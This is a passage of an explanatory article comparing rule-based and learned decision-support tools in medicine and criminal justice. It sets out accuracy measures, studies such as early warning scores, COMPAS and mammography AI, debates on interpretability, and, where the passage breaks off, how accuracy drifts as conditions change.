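# Non-learning and learning decision-support systems compared on accuracy, accountability and human oversight

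## What distinguishes a decision tool that learns from one that does not?

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, a warning or a recommendation to a person or body that has to decide. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who are getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks to judge whether a borrower will repay. Risk scores are older than the software, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces them back to a model of parole violations that Burgess published in 1928. People can disregard the output, and many never look at it. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) cites a review of clinical settings in which practitioners used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

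Most of these tools use weights, which are numbers that determine how much each fact, such as a fast pulse or a previous arrest, counts towards the result. Tools can differ in who or what set the weights, and in whether the weights change while the tool is in use.

| Kind of tool | Who or what set the weights | What changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule tool | People, by judgement and discussion | A decision by people to revise the rules |
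| Fixed fitted model | A calculation on past cases, before use | Nothing, until the developer issues a new version |
| Updating model | A calculation on past cases, repeated during use | Every refit, on a schedule or continuously |

Tools with hand-written rules and models that are fitted once and then fixed both count as non-learning, because neither changes during use. The fixed models did learn from data when they were fitted. AI laws use other tests to draw their boundaries.

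### Rules that people write

The best-known early example is MYCIN, an expert system that a Stanford University group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by its makers, describes a store of if–then rules and a separate procedure for chaining them together. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the program tried to establish C by working backwards through B to A, then asking the doctor whether A was true. Specialists in infectious disease supplied the knowledge, about 600 rules in all. The makers chose this form partly because the specialists could follow a chain of rules and criticise it.

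British hospitals now routinely use a much simpler rule-based tool, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, launched it in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. Staff take six measurements they would take anyway, note whether the patient needs extra oxygen, and add up the points. The following example scores an invented patient using the ranges in the College's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

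| Measurement | Patient | Range on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 104 | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 °C | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

A patient with a total of 5 or 6 should have an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness, and a patient with 7 or more should have an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. With one more breath per minute, this patient would be breathing 25 times per minute, which scores 3 points instead of 2, and the total would reach 7. The College calls the score an aid and "not a substitute for competent clinical judgement", and it tells staff that their concern about a patient should always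 override a low score.

The committee settled these weights by discussion, after looking at an analysis of how existing scores performed and comparing the normal ranges that other scores used. Its members then tested the result on almost 200,000 sets of observations from one hospital. A committee also has to decide on any revision, even when new evidence prompts it. In the 2012 version, a score of 3 on any single measurement raised the same level of alert as a total of 5. Later analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care on that basis would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes, so the 2017 committee lowered the alert level for a single score of 3.

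### Weights that come from past cases

A fitted model replaces the discussion with a calculation. The workhorse is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted facts about a person into a score *s* and converts the score into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A computer finds the weights by searching for the set that gives the smallest total penalty on past cases. The penalty grows as the prediction moves away from what happened. If the model gives a patient a 30% risk and the event occurs, the penalty is 1.20 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.3). If the event does not occur, the penalty is 0.36.

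A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge, using only whether they had been admitted in the previous year. Of the 1,000 patients in its records, 400 had an earlier admission, and 120 of them (30%) came back. Of the 600 without one, 60 (10%) came back. The regression's penalty is smallest when the starting value is −2.20 and the weight for an earlier admission is 1.35. A new patient with an earlier admission then scores −0.85, which the formula converts to 30%. With a single yes-or-no fact, the regression just reproduces the observed rates. With twenty overlapping facts, it has to find the best compromise among them, which nobody could do by eye.

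The hospital now copies the two numbers into its software and does not update them, which makes the tool a fixed fitted model. In five years it will still give this kind of patient a 30% risk, even if their actual readmission rate has changed.

Suppose instead that the hospital refits the model every month on that month's 1,000 patients. In April it opens a follow-up clinic for people with repeated admissions, and only 80 of 400 return to the hospital. The refit lowers the weight from 1.35 to 0.81, and the same patient now has a predicted risk of 20%. If the software issues a warning at 25%, that patient would have triggered one in March but does not in May, although no one has edited a rule. The frozen model would have kept predicting 30%, an instance of drift. But refitting also has drawbacks. Chance alone moves the observed rate among 400 patients by two or three percentage points from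 month to month, so the weights reflect noise as well as real change. Anyone who wants to reconstruct a March warning also needs the March weights, which somebody must have kept.

People still choose an updating model's data, its refitting schedule and the level at which it issues a warning. Meyer notes more generally that algorithmic support depends on a long series of such decisions, many of them unspecified, from the choice of data sources to what an organisation does with the output.

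Most machine-learning products in use are frozen between releases. The developer trains, tests and ships a model, and its weights do not change until the next version. The same is true of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training sets their billions of weights, and the vendor serves the same weights to everyone until it replaces the model. A user's text and any documents the software looks up change the input, and therefore the answer, but not the weights. Conversations may at most be used to train a later version. A frozen model can still give different answers to the same question on the same day, because vendors usually let the software pick words partly at random. An organisation that rents a model over the internet may also have to accept a replacement on a date the vendor chooses.

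### Learning, complexity and opacity

A tool that learned from data can be as easy to understand as a rule-based one, as two scores printed in Ustun and Rudin's paper show. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke by adding one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. The other score estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for youth at release, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older. An algorithm fitted that score to 22,530 records. Both scores are five lines long, and nothing on the printed card shows whether experts or an algorithm set the points.

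Short fitted scores can also work for hard problems. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes an algorithm that produces point scores for the risk of death in intensive care. One of these scores uses 15 variables. The paper reports that the algorithm's scores perform as well as black-box models, whose workings a person cannot follow.

Rules can become unreadable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency: a person may be able to work through the whole model in reasonable time, make sense of each part separately, or understand only how the training procedure behaves. By the strictest meaning, size matters more than type, and an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. MYCIN's doctors could inspect any one of its 600 rules, but keeping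 all of them in mind at once was much harder. A learning algorithm can also produce rules, and their form then guarantees little about how easy they are to understand. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that rule-based models built with well-known toolkits show known defects, and links the absence of those defects to explanations that are easy to compute.

The boundary between written and fitted weights is blurred. *Man and machine, sharing the decision making effort*, a blog post quoting an article in the medical journal JAMA, places algorithms on a continuum according to how much of their structure people fixed in advance. NEWS is near the human end, though it is partly based on data. Many regression scores are in the middle, because experts chose which facts to include and rounded the weights by hand. Whether a tool changes in use is a clearer test and usually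 easier to check.

### A rule system from 2026

Designers still choose hand-written rules for some new systems. Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, specify a system for MYCIN's old task, choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the microbe. The software checks that the inputs are complete and consistent. Clinical rules then propose classes of antibiotic, and a separate layer of rules can block the proposal, for instance because a drug with a narrower range would be enough. The system outputs either a drug class or an explicit abstention, never a ranking or a probability. It gives one of five reasons for each abstention: missing inputs, a risk the rules cannot assess, conflicting signals, an excluded type of case, or remaining ambiguity.

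The designers acknowledge that the system gives no output in cases where a statistical model would have extrapolated, and that experts have to write every rule and update it as policy changes. In return, staff can trace each output to the rule that produced it, and identical inputs always give identical outputs. Gárate and colleagues accept that machine learning may be more suitable where coverage matters most or where large outcome datasets exist. Their evaluation method uses synthetic cases with predefined answers and no real patients, so it can show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules are good.

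### Three ways to measure accuracy

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Say two patients on a ward deteriorate, with scores of 7 and 4, and three do not, with scores of 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorated with one who did not. In five of these pairs, the patient who deteriorated has the higher score, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

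Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that turn out to be right, and it can be low even when a score ranks patients by risk fairly well. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score*, applied a version of NEWS without the oxygen item to 3,168 emergency patients with serious heart, lung-clot or aortic conditions at a Beijing hospital. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.750. With a warning at 3 points or more, the score flagged 68.2% of the 129 patients who died (88 people) and 28.4% of the 3,039 who survived (about 863). Only 88 of some 951 warnings were therefore right, a positive predictive value of 9%. If one patient in five had died, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made more than a third of the warnings right. Because the figure depends on how common the outcome is, a hospital cannot carry it over from another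 hospital's study.

Calibration is the match between predicted and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk will have the outcome. NEWS has no calibration of its own because it gives points, not probabilities; Liu and colleagues had to fit a regression to their own patients to turn the points into risks. A tool that does give probabilities can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Ustun and Rudin built several five-item scores from the re-arrest records. Their own method reached an AUROC of 0.699, and a common shortcut, which rescales the weights and then rounds them, reached 0.692. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.4 percentage points with their method and 24.2 with the shortcut. The shortcut's score would therefore rank prisoners almost as well, but its percentages would badly mislead a judge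 who took them at face value. A tool can also be well calibrated and unable to rank people. One of Ustun and Rudin's marketing models gave every customer an 11.9% chance of responding, close to the 11.3% who did respond, but its AUROC was 0.5.

### Accuracy, answerability and control

All three measures concern accuracy, which leaves many other questions about a tool unanswered. To test MYCIN, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had eight outside specialists judge prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases without knowing that a program had written some of them. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. The evaluators admitted that ten cases is a small sample, and they listed questions the test had not settled, including whether doctors would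 accept the program and what its legal implications were. MYCIN never entered routine practice, mainly because a doctor had to type in every fact.

Any comparison of learning and non-learning tools has to assess accuracy, answerability and human control separately, because a tool can have one without the others. Answerability is whether someone can find an error and answer for it. Human control is whether people can in practice correct, ignore or stop the tool. A hospital may have an accurate model but be unable to explain a warning from last March because nobody kept the weights. It may also use a score that every nurse can add up by hand but that no junior nurse dares to contradict on a night shift.

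## Is the learning system more accurate?

Whether the learning system is more accurate depends on the task. When a tool uses a few facts already known to matter, such as age and previous arrests, a model fitted to data is usually only slightly more accurate than a short formula or a hand-written rule. On large sets of hospital records, the best fitted models are clearly more accurate, though some commercial ones do no better than a score that a nurse can add up. On images and free text, hand-written rules are far less accurate than fitted models. Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that stay fixed after fitting, and few researchers have compared a model that keeps updating with a hand-written rule tool.

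### Formulas and experts

The oldest studies compared formulas with people. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcome, such as recovery from mental illness or success on parole. In all but one, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies and counted any fixed procedure as mechanical. The procedures were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They did clearly better in 63 studies, roughly the same in 65 and worse in 8. The experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

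Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula's weights need not be fitted to data. People can choose the relevant facts, put them on a common scale on which higher values predict a higher outcome, and add them up with equal weights. In one example, judges forecast the first-year marks of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each. Their forecasts correlated 0.33 with the real marks. A formula that copied the judges' own weighting, but applied it consistently to every student, reached 0.50. A regression reached 0.69 on the students used to fit it and 0.57 on new students, while equal weights reached 0.60.

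Equal weights lose so little because related facts carry much of the same information. Suppose that two facts, on a common scale, correlate 0.5 with each other, and that the best possible formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. The correlation between the best total and the equal-weight total is then

(2 + 1)(1 + 0.5) / √(7 × 3) = 0.98

where 7 and 3 are the variances of the two totals. If the best formula correlates 0.50 with the outcome, equal weights therefore correlate 0.49. With two unrelated facts the figure is still 0.47. It drops to 0.39 only if, in addition, one fact deserves ten times the weight of the other. Fitted weights also pick up noise from the sample, which is why the Illinois regression lost so much on new students. With few past cases, that loss can exceed the small advantage of having the right weights.

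An equal-weight formula is a hand-written rule tool, so Dawes's result explains why points set by a committee can work well. The formula still depends on people knowing which facts to include. The result also doesn't cover patterns that no weighted sum can express, and later models have gained the most accuracy from these patterns.

### Six early warning scores in seven hospitals

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) applied six scores to 362,926 general-ward stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of them (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or went directly from it to intensive care, which the study counted as deterioration. AUROC measured how well each score predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

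Three of the scores are sets of hand-written rules: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three are commercial models that were fitted to data and then fixed. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes the Epic Deterioration Index as an ordinal logistic regression, which is logistic regression for graded outcomes. Its maker, Epic, supplied the record software for 48% of US hospital beds in 2022. The Rothman Index is also a statistical composite. eCART uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

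The scores use different scales, so Edelson and colleagues matched their warning levels. They took the moderate-risk level of NEWS, 5 points, and for every other score chose the level that detected the share of deteriorations closest to that of NEWS, counting each reading separately. The table uses those levels but counts whole hospital stays.

| Score | Kind of tool | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning, hours |
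|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Fixed fitted model | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 22 |
| NEWS2 | Hand-written rule tool | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 28 |
| NEWS | Hand-written rule tool | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 31 |
| Rothman Index | Fixed fitted model | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 | 20 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Fixed fitted model | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 31 |
| MEWS | Hand-written rule tool | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 | 26 |

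At this moderate level, eCART alerted on 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed 66 more deteriorations, or about 630 fewer patients with alerts for each additional miss. Most hospitals short of nurses would probably accept that trade-off. But eCART's first alert came later, giving a median of 22 hours' warning compared with 31 for NEWS.

At the high-risk level, equivalent to 7 points on NEWS, eCART alerted on 4,809 fewer patients than NEWS, detected 1,473 more deteriorations and gave 11 hours' warning rather than 8. The Epic index alerted on 13,495 fewer patients than NEWS, but it detected 2,271 fewer deteriorations and its median warning was one hour.

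Fitting a model to data therefore did not guarantee better accuracy. Of the three fitted models, one clearly beat NEWS, one tied with it on AUROC and one did worse. The label "AI" is no guide either, because Edelson and colleagues apply it to all three commercial scores, while Yale New Haven Health (2024) called eCART the only one of the six to use advanced machine learning.

Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, had a financial stake in the result. Both hold patent rights in eCART that pay royalties, and Edelson also holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind it. The design may also have helped eCART slightly. The researchers calculated eCART and the three hand-written scores from the records afterwards, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores had run live on the wards, where staff could see and act on them. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey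 and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this effect by calculating eCART both ways for 162,335 stays. The AUROC was 0.825 from the records and 0.817 live, a difference far too small to account for eCART's lead at Yale.

It is harder to tell how much of eCART's lead comes from the learning method. eCART uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results and trends, while NEWS uses seven simple observations. Two of eCART's most influential inputs, the fastest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the previous 24 hours, appear in none of the other five scores. But a committee could in principle write a rule that uses the worst reading of the past day. Edelson and colleagues credit both the extra inputs and the boosting method, which handles missing values and combinations of facts well, but their study cannot separate the two effects.

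The ranking of the systems below eCART also depends on a hospital's staff time and its tolerance for false alarms. *Partial VOROS* (2025) reanalyses the published curves for NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index, setting a minimum share of warnings that must be correct and a maximum share of cases that staff have time to check. NEWS2 did best when staff could check few cases and required a high share of correct warnings. With the same limited time but more tolerance for false alarms, the Rothman Index found more deteriorations. Once staff could check more than 5% of cases, NEWS did best. A single AUROC averages over all these situations, including many that no ward would choose.

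### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The largest study of eCART also comes from its developers. Churpek and colleagues tested it on 1,769,461 past stays at 21 US hospitals that had not supplied its training data. It had an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS. In 205,946 later stays, with eCART running live, the figures were 0.828 and 0.767. An earlier eCART, a logistic regression from 2014, scored 0.775 on the past stays, only 0.009 above NEWS. In the largest of the three health systems, this earlier version scored slightly higher than the new one on the past stays (0.812 against 0.807) but lower in the later test.

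The standard methods had less success at a hospital in Wigan, in the north of England. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, random forests (large collections of decision trees) and boosted trees on data from 32,787 of the hospital's patients. All of them did worse than NEWS2, and the team dropped them. A Cox model worked. This is a regression that estimates a patient's momentary risk of an event and recalculates it as new readings arrive. Its weights stay fixed, and NEWS2 is one of its inputs.

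In live use on 2,625 patients, 60% of the Cox model's red alerts were right, against 16% of NEWS2 alerts at 7 points or more. But the red alert was set much more strictly, and caught only 14% of deteriorations, while NEWS2 caught 38%. Comparing the model's amber alert with NEWS2 at 9 points is fairer because they caught similar shares of deteriorations, 20% and 18%. The amber alerts were right 45% of the time and the NEWS2 alerts 23%. That is still a large gain, but it rests on 86 deteriorations in one hospital, and the team that built the model also evaluated it.

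Other comparisons vary widely. The January 2026 paper *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission using machine learning* reports AUROCs of 0.82 for boosted trees, 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.67 for NEWS on patients outside the development data. *MultiCardioNet* cites an earlier review of six studies, in which statistical models averaged 0.80 and point scores 0.73. Staff using the models had to examine 4.9 patients to find one true case, compared with 7.1 using the point scores. However, *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other early warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups.

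Epic's products scored lower on average in outside tests than in the company's own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies. The Deterioration Index came close, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against the 0.80 reported from Epic's own sites, although results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 and seven of the fifteen test sites were Yale hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model averaged 0.65, where the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and its end-of-life index averaged 0.76 against a reported 0.89. The Yale ranking does not hold everywhere. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Deterioration Index appeared to beat NEWS in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University that defined deterioration differently.

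Epic's newer sepsis model is more accurate than its older one, though both were fitted to data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared them on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The old model, a logistic regression, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, while the new one, which uses boosted trees, had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 and was better at every site. Boosting was only one of the changes. The old model had used antibiotic orders as an input, which doctors tend to place only after suspecting an infection, and each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients. Even so, when the new model's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

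A tool with a middling AUROC can still help patients. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals. Mortality among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the index, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in staffing, but a moderately accurate alert may save more lives than a more accurate one if staff respond promptly to the first and ignore the second.

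### Small tables of clinical and social data

In the late 2010s, several studies found that complex models performed no better than simple regressions on modestly sized tables of data. *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. A typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, the machine-learning models performed better, by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81, which suggests that less rigorous testing produced much of their apparent advantage. Both kinds of model were fitted to data and then left unchanged, so the review measures the value of complexity, not of learning itself.

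The Fragile Families Challenge tested the same idea on people's lives. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school marks and eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in marks and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which was only slightly better than a regression that used four facts. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families and found events that no entry could have used, because they happened after the data ended or the survey had not asked about them.

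The best-known case in criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial tool with a 137-item questionnaire that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested it on the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In about 65% of cases, COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. A logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions was right in about 67%. Volunteers recruited online, who were given a short description of each defendant, were right 62% of the time on average, and 67% when their answers were combined by majority vote.

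*The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the claim about the volunteers. It found that people predicted about as accurately as the algorithms when they learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Without that feedback, or with more information about each defendant, the algorithms were more accurate. The finding that two facts predict as accurately as COMPAS still stands. In *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (2022), Katsikopoulos and Canellas generalise from such cases and argue that complex algorithms do not consistently predict human behaviour better than simple rules of thumb. They cite elections, criminal profiling and bail as areas where the algorithms have done worse.

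Newer methods have weakened the old result on small tables. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes a neural network, trained on millions of artificial tables, that can make predictions from a new table without a separate round of fitting. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees and the other leading methods. Richer records can also help. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) used day-by-day Danish registry data on jobs, income and health to predict early death, and did better than several simpler models. Neither study shows that complex models can predict re-arrest or eviction well from a short list of facts that omits much of what decides those outcomes.

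### Images and free text

A risk score starts from facts that already mean something, such as a pulse or a prior conviction, but a digital mammogram is a grid of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually. Anyone writing rules for reading it has to define a suspicious shape in terms of these values, for every breast density and camera angle. For decades engineers designed such features by hand and used a program to combine them. This approach fell out of favor in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network that learned its own features in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. The correct name was missing from the network's five top-ranked labels for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

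Breast screening went through the same change. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) studied the older software in 323,973 American women. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, so it did not improve detection.

A Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, tested a deep-learning system on about 106,000 women. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every examination without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results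 had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. The trial did not compare the software with a rule-based system, but no rule-based system has a comparable result.

Free text poses a similar problem, since no list of rules covers every way of describing a stomach ache. In medical diagnosis, though, a hand-built system remained competitive until recently. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses* (Feldman et al., 2025) compared two chatbots with DXplain, a diagnostic program that specialists in Boston have updated by hand since the 1980s. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of 36 cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. The sample was too small to show which system was more accurate, and the researchers came from the laboratory that makes DXplain. A person also had to translate each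 case into DXplain's fixed vocabulary, while the chatbots could read ordinary prose.

Randomised trials have since tested whether a language model's advice helps doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access had left much of its advice unused. In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment and follow-up, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without.

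Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, with and without a language model that checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed the visits judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, co-ran the study. Developers have since replaced the models behind all of these results with much stronger ones, so the results probably understate how good the advice is now.

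### Can a readable model match an opaque one?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of the risk-score method behind the re-arrest card described earlier, argues that a model rarely has to be opaque to be accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin writes that complex and simple models often perform about equally when the data consist of meaningful facts and have been prepared well. A readable model also makes the data easier to prepare, because people can see its errors and improve the inputs. Rudin's main example is a three-line rule list for the Broward County data that is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

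Data are finite and noisy, so many different models usually score almost as well as the best one. If a model is right in 70% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone moves that figure by about 1.4 percentage points, and a rival at 69% may be just as good. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a mathematical condition under which some of these near-best models are simple. Suppose that for every complex model, some simple model makes almost the same predictions. If the set of near-best models is wide enough to include every model that close to some complex model, it must include at least one simple model. Noise widens the set, so simple models should do best where outcomes are hard to predict, as in criminal justice.

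The statistician Leo Breiman had described the same multiplicity in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) but drew nearly the opposite lesson, that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. Semenova and colleagues' condition does not settle the disagreement, because nobody can tell in advance whether the set is wide enough for a given problem. Rudin accepts that finding the simple model may take heavy computation and expert time. A hospital without either may get a more accurate tool by running a standard boosting package.

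Tests across many datasets partly support both sides. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison on nearly 100 standard datasets, in which using a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them and some accuracy on the rest. The eCART results look like an example of such a loss, but they are weaker evidence against Rudin than they appear, because the readable rivals had far fewer inputs and the studies included no short score fitted to all 97 inputs. The 15-variable scores for predicting deaths in intensive care, which matched black-box models, suggest that such a score might close much of the gap.

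The philosopher Alex John London objects on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London points out that doctors have long used treatments such as lithium without knowing how they work, because trials showed they were effective. On that view, a hospital should demand proof of accuracy first, and should not give up correct diagnoses to get a readable model. The argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is equally accurate.

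### What makes the gap large or small

Whether a learning system is more accurate depends mostly on the form of the input. If people already know which facts matter and can measure them easily, a sum of points captures most of the predictive information in those facts. A model has to learn what to look for when the input is an image, a recording or a page of notes. Katsikopoulos and Canellas are sceptical of complex predictions of human behaviour but do not dispute the success of deep learning with images and speech.

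Complex models also need many past cases in which the outcome occurred. Boosted trees trained on 2,050 deteriorations at the Wigan hospital were less accurate than NEWS2, whereas eCART's boosted trees, developed with more than 32,000 transfers to intensive care, performed better in their own comparison. Sample size is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference, but a rare outcome in a single hospital is a poor basis for a model with many inputs.

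The learning system's advantage grows when combinations of readings and trends matter. NEWS2 gives the same points to a patient who has breathed fast for years as to one who began an hour ago, and Joshi and colleagues describe how it keeps issuing alerts for the first. A model that uses the previous day's readings can tell these patients apart. The advantage also grows for groups whose normal readings differ from those the rule was designed for. Among 154,759 obstetric stays, Churpek and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.909 for boosted eCART and 0.758 for NEWS, about twice the gap across all patients. The older logistic eCART scored only 0.708, so fitting weights to data was not enough. The model probably also had to let the meaning of one reading depend on others.

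Noisy data reduces the learning system's advantage in accuracy, because a flexible model has few extra patterns to find and may fit random variation. INSEAD Knowledge cites financial data, where analysts at Morgan Stanley found that simple trading rules worked well. Re-arrest and eviction are similarly noisy because they depend so much on later events.

These conditions can suggest which system will be more accurate, but the choice has to be based on local data. INSEAD Knowledge recommends using a simple model as the benchmark that a complex one has to beat, as do Katsikopoulos and Canellas. A hospital can do this by comparing the tools on its own patients, at the number of alerts its staff can handle. In Wigan, three kinds of learned model failed that test during development, and the hospital kept using NEWS2 alongside the one that passed.

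## What happens to accuracy when conditions change?

A local comparison like the one in Wigan measures a tool's accuracy only for the months when the hospital ran it. Afterwards, the patients, equipment and treatments all change. Fixed tools often still rank people fairly well, but their predicted risks drift away from the actual rates. Refitting can correct this. But an updating model also learns from outcomes that its own warnings have affected, and in some simulations it became less accurate than a model that was never updated.

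### Three sources of drift

The hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients a month can illustrate each source. The 400 patients with an earlier admission had a 30% risk of returning, and the other 600 had a 10% risk. The software issues a warning when a patient's risk reaches 25%.

The mix of patients may change. If 700 of the 1,000 patients now have an earlier admission, the overall readmission rate rises from 18% to 24%. The fixed fitted model is still right about both groups, and refitting it would change its weights only by chance. But staff now receive 700 warnings a month instead of 400. A hand-written rule tool such as NEWS would also issue more alerts if a ward had more seriously ill patients. The fixed model's percentages become inaccurate only if the new patients differ in a way it does not record, such as age. An updating model would adjust its average for the group but still could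 not distinguish older patients from younger ones.

A change in record-keeping can do more damage. Suppose the hospital starts counting overnight observation stays as admissions, which moves 100 low-risk patients into the earlier-admission group. The group's readmission rate drops to 26% (130 of 500), but the fixed model still predicts 30% for everyone in it. An updating model predicts 26% after its next refit, but having an earlier admission now separates patients by risk less well. Measurement changes can also affect hand-written rules. If a ward buys oximeters that read two percentage points lower, the oxygen saturation reading for the invented patient who scored 6 on NEWS drops from 95% to 93%. The patient gains a point and reaches the emergency level without being any sicker.

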